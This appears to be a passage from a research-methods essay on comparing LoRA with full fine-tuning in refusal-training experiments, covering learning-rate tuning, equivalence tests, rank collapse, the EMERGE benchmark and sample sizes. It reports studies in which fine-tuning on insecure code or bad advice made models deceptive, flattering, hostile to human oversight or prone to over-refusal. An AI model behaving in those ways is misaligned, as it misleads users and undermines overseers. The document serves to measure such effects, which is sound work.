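An experiment can show that a constraint removes a side effect only if the side effect occurs without the constraint. Drake and Eberstadt point out that their test of a penalty on update size could show only that a size limit doesn't create misalignment, because full fine-tuning on insecure code caused almost none. Their truncation test was better designed because it included fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which did cause misalignment.

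All arms of the experiment should update the same weight matrices. If full fine-tuning updates the embeddings and LoRA leaves them frozen, a difference in side effects could come from either the rank or the choice of matrices. Researchers should also report LoRA's scaling factor α at every rank, and either keep α/r constant or tune it at each rank, because otherwise rank and update strength change together.

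### Tuning every arm separately

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows how much a comparison can depend on learning rates. Its main test used a 400-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads text but does not write it. The researchers trained the encoder on 29,095 examples to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They did this 15 times with rank-16 LoRA and 15 times with full fine-tuning, each time changing the random seed, which determines the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights.

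The first runs used preset learning rates, ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, a ratio based on earlier work. Later runs tested six rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and the best rate was chosen on validation data. For both methods, this was a quarter of the preset rate. On the validation data, LoRA did 3.4 points worse at its preset rate than at its best rate, and full fine-tuning did 0.2 points worse.

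The table gives accuracy on the test data, averaged over the safe and unsafe prompts so that each class counts equally.

| Learning rates | LoRA (%) | Full (%) | Full minus LoRA (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | 82.57 | 84.63 | +2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Chosen by search | 84.45 | 84.07 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 |

Full fine-tuning's lead disappeared once each method had its own tuned learning rate. The original tenfold ratio between the rates was right, but both rates were too high, which hurt LoRA much more than full fine-tuning.

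The hyperparameter search needs data separate from the test data. In an earlier search, researchers picked LoRA's learning rate on the test data and gained 1.04 to 1.34 points. They calculated that picking the highest of several noisy scores would by itself produce a gain of about 1.03 points.

An ordinary significance test cannot show that two methods are equally good, because a small or noisy experiment can also fail to find a difference. In an equivalence test, researchers first set a margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant in either direction. They then run two tests, each at the 5% level, to check that the true difference is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper limit. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

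The equivalence margin was two points either way. At the preset rates, the interval excluded zero, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but the interval extended past two points, so it was unclear whether the lead was large enough to matter. At the searched rates, the methods counted as equivalent because the whole interval lay inside the margin.

The choice of margin could have decided the first result. With a one-point margin, the interval from 1.17 to 2.95 would have shown that the methods were not equivalent, and with a three-point margin, that they were. The researchers had therefore fixed the margin before any run, based on the test's precision (one run's score had a standard error of about 0.9 points).

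For each arm of an experiment on side effects, researchers should pick the learning rate that gives the fewest side effects on validation prompts among runs that reach 95% refusal. They should not simply pick the rate at which each method learns best, because Liu and colleagues note that full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. The final comparison should use new runs and new prompts.

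Few studies meet these standards. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* reviewed 64 papers that proposed or compared parameter-efficient methods. Only nine clearly documented repeated training runs of both the new method and its main competitor, and only seven showed that they had chosen each method's learning rate from at least three options on separate validation data. Most of the other papers were unclear, so some may have done more than they reported.

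### When high rank collapses

Using the same settings at every rank can make high rank look disastrous. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on hard mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, keeping the learning rate, schedule, number of passes through the data and α the same at every rank.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
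| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Accuracy collapsed between ranks 64 and 128. Larger batches moved the collapse to a lower rank. With 128 sampled answers per batch instead of 64, at eight answers per problem, rank 64 scored only 8.7%. A second seed gave almost the same results at rank 64, 73.8% with the smaller batches and 8.6% with the larger ones, so the collapse was not a single unlucky run.

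Collapse is not a general property of high rank. Kazakov and Javat say that tuning each rank separately could move the boundary for collapse, and they note that Thinking Machines Lab saw none at rank 128 with the same base model. Larger batches also meant fewer training steps, because every run made one pass through the data.

Kazakov and Javat did not measure side effects. If they had, the collapsed models would probably have done badly on most tests, and side effects would have appeared to rise sharply at rank 128. A reader could easily have credited low rank with preventing damage that unsuitable settings caused. Comparing only runs that learned the intended behaviour equally well would exclude the collapsed models, and tuning the settings separately for each rank might prevent the collapse.

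The measured rank of each update also matters, because it can be far below the limit. Raising the limit from rank 8 to rank 256 increased the effective rank of the updates only from 4.7 to 18.0. Results from a "rank 256" arm may therefore be weak evidence about updates that use 256 directions.

### Measuring side effects

Models with similar scores on the target task can behave very differently on other prompts. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also reports results for a 400-million-parameter decoder, a model that writes text, trained to give its verdict as a word. At the preset learning rates, its accuracy was 78.7% with LoRA and 81.3% with full fine-tuning. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the LoRA models wrongly flagged 66.0%, compared with 45.7% for the fully fine-tuned models. An 8-billion-parameter model given instructions but no extra training flagged 2.6%.

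The side effects of refusal training need at least three separate tests:

- **Ability:** mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with written answers and a separate count of refusals.
- **Over-refusal:** harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The 250 in XSTest leave a standard error of about 2.5 points when a model refuses 20% of them, so detecting a five-point difference takes a larger set such as OR-Bench.
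- **Conduct:** honesty, flattery and behaviour on open questions unrelated to the training.

Each arm also needs a control model trained on the same data, but with the harmful requests and refusals replaced by ordinary requests and answers of similar length. Comparing the two models separates the effects of learning to refuse from those of fine-tuning in general. This matters because Drake and Eberstadt found that all their instruction-tuned models drifted back towards the base model's activations by a similar angle, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code and whether training used LoRA or all the weights.

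### A profile instead of a single rate

A single misalignment rate is a poor summary of a model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight kinds of behaviour separately: toxic content, hostility to human oversight, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery. For each training dataset, it leaves out items on the same subject, so a model trained on insecure code is not scored on writing malware.

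The score for each behaviour is the increase in its rate, divided by the largest increase that was possible:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If deception rises from 50% to 70%, the score is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, but an equal rise in toxic content, from 0% to 20%, scores only 0.2. Deception rates were already 46% to 70% before fine-tuning, so deception's high scores partly reflect this formula. An experiment that compares training methods should also report the raw rates.

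Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and also tested the resulting 104 models on the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. The rate on those questions tracked the average EMERGE score well (rank correlation 0.84), but it could not be used to tell which behaviours had changed. When two models had identical rates, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what resampling the test items would produce. The eight models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions but an average score of 0.18 for discrimination.

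EMERGE also measures coherence, refusals and ability. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average misalignment score, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Domingues and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA throughout, with one run per model and dataset, so their results don't show how rank affects the profile. Running the benchmark at different ranks could show this.

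### Scoring the answers

In an experiment on refusal training, researchers should report refusals alongside every misalignment rate. EMERGE counts refusing a request for dangerous content as good behaviour, so a model that refuses everything would look perfectly aligned under that rule. It leaves out refusals to factual questions because there is no answer to check.

Incoherent answers raise a similar problem. When Drake and Eberstadt reproduced an earlier insecure-code experiment, 4.8% of all answers were misaligned, or 6.6% of the coherent ones. If one training method produces more incoherent answers than another, the choice of denominator can change the size or even the direction of the gap between their misalignment rates. Reporting both rates and the share of incoherent answers avoids the problem.

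The scores also depend on the judge and its thresholds. With the usual alignment threshold of 30, a method that shifts many answers from 35 to 25 appears to cause a sudden change. Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different model families and tested several thresholds. An experiment on rank should do the same, and should also hide from the judges which arm produced each answer.

High agreement between judges is less reassuring when bad answers are rare. Drake and Eberstadt's judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 answers. The two disagreed on the other 2.2%, about 15 answers, while the study's main comparison was between rates of 3.4% and 0.3%. Human reviewers should therefore check every answer that either judge marks as misaligned and a random sample of the rest.

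Longer answers have more room for something harmful, so researchers should compare answer lengths across arms. Drake and Eberstadt did this and found no clear link between length and misalignment. Answer length in the training data can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* found that an apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once it matched answer lengths.

### How many answers?

Finding no bad answers does not show that a model never gives them. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 800 independent answers is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

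p = 1 − 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.0037.

If a test finds no bad answers in 800, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.37%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of answers gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. A service that gives a million similar answers a day could therefore still produce about 3,700 bad ones daily.

Suppose instead that a LoRA model gives 27 bad answers in 800 and a fully fine-tuned model gives 3. These rates, 3.4% and 0.4%, are close to the ones Drake and Eberstadt found. The difference is 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.3. If the two models had the same true rate, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 experiments.

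That calculation treats the 800 answers as independent, but they would usually be 100 answers to each of eight questions. A single question that provokes bad answers can account for much of the total. Drake and Eberstadt allowed for this by resampling the questions as well as the answers. Their interval for the difference between LoRA models trained on insecure and secure code ran from 0.8 to 6.3 points, about twice as wide as 800 independent answers would give. Adding questions would narrow the interval more than adding answers to the same eight.

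### Why training runs are the unit of replication

The comparison of 27 with 3 also covers only two models, while the claim is about training methods. Another run of the same method with a different seed could produce a noticeably different model. Collecting more answers from these two models would make the estimate for each more precise but would not show how much runs vary.

If the true rates of different runs vary with a standard deviation of s, the standard error for a method's average rate is

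√( s²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn) ),

where k is the number of runs and n the number of answers from each. Suppose that p is 3.4% and s is 1.5 points.

| Runs | Answers per run | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 0.8 |

Ten times as many answers from one model barely help, while spreading the original 800 over eight models halves the error.

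A single run can be misleading. In Kazakov and Javat's results, DoRA, a variant of LoRA, scored 84.0% with the first seed and full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, a lead of 6.7 points for DoRA. Averaged over three seeds, the scores were 74.4% and 73.2%, a lead of only 1.2 points.

A very simple test uses only the order of the runs from best to worst. With three runs per method, every LoRA run would do better than every full fine-tuning run, or the reverse, 10% of the time by chance. With four, this falls to 2.9%, so a two-sided test needs at least four runs per method to reach significance at the 5% level.

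Detecting small effects takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, each method needs about

2 × (2.8s/d)²

runs. If over-refusal varies between runs by 5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per method. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the share of harmless prompts that small classifiers flagged varied by as much as 13 to 18 points between runs. At 15 points, the same comparison would take 141 runs per method. Larger chat models may vary less, so a few pilot runs should come first.

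The experiment would be large but manageable, at 400 training runs. The arms require eight kinds of run: LoRA at five ranks, full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning with a size limit, and the random subspace. The early-stopped and truncated models come from the full fine-tuning runs. Trying six learning rates with three seeds each takes 144 runs across the eight kinds. Sixteen final runs of each kind and an equal number of matched harmless controls add the other 256.

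Askin and colleagues report that a LoRA run on a model with 7 to 14 billion parameters took 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end GPU. At that speed, 400 runs would take about 130 to 500 GPU-hours. Full fine-tuning and testing the models would take additional time.

### The durability test

A constraint that reduces side effects would be less useful if it also made refusals easier to lose in later training. The last stage therefore trains every arm further on the same examples of harmless instructions, in the same order and with the same learning rate and number of steps.

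The researchers should merge each adapter into the model's weights before the later training, so that every arm starts it as an ordinary model. Otherwise the LoRA arms, unlike the others, might keep training the same matrices that hold their refusals. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good answers in a suitable way, by merging the first adapter and attaching a new one with the same settings. The researchers should run the whole test once with a new LoRA adapter and once with full fine-tuning, because the method of later training strongly affects how much safety a model loses.

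The models being compared start with the same refusal rate, but some may refuse more firmly than others. Recording the probability of a refusal on each prompt would reveal this. The researchers measure refusals after 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, and count a refusal as lost only if the model gives a coherent harmful answer. They also measure how well each model has learned the new instructions, since a model might keep its refusals only because it learned less.

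The claim passes if the 90% interval for LoRA's advantage on harmless prompts over full fine-tuning stopped at the same refusal rate lies entirely above five points. It fails if the interval lies entirely below five, even if LoRA is slightly better. If the interval includes five, the result is inconclusive and more runs are needed. To credit low rank in particular, LoRA must also beat the size-limited arm and the random subspace by the same margin.

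The durability result needs its own margin, perhaps also five points after 1,000 examples. If LoRA passes the first test and its refusal rate is no more than that margin below full fine-tuning's, low rank has reduced side effects without a meaningful loss of durability. If LoRA passes the first test but loses many more refusals than full fine-tuning, it may still suit a model that nobody will train further, but it would be a poor choice for one that customers will fine-tune.
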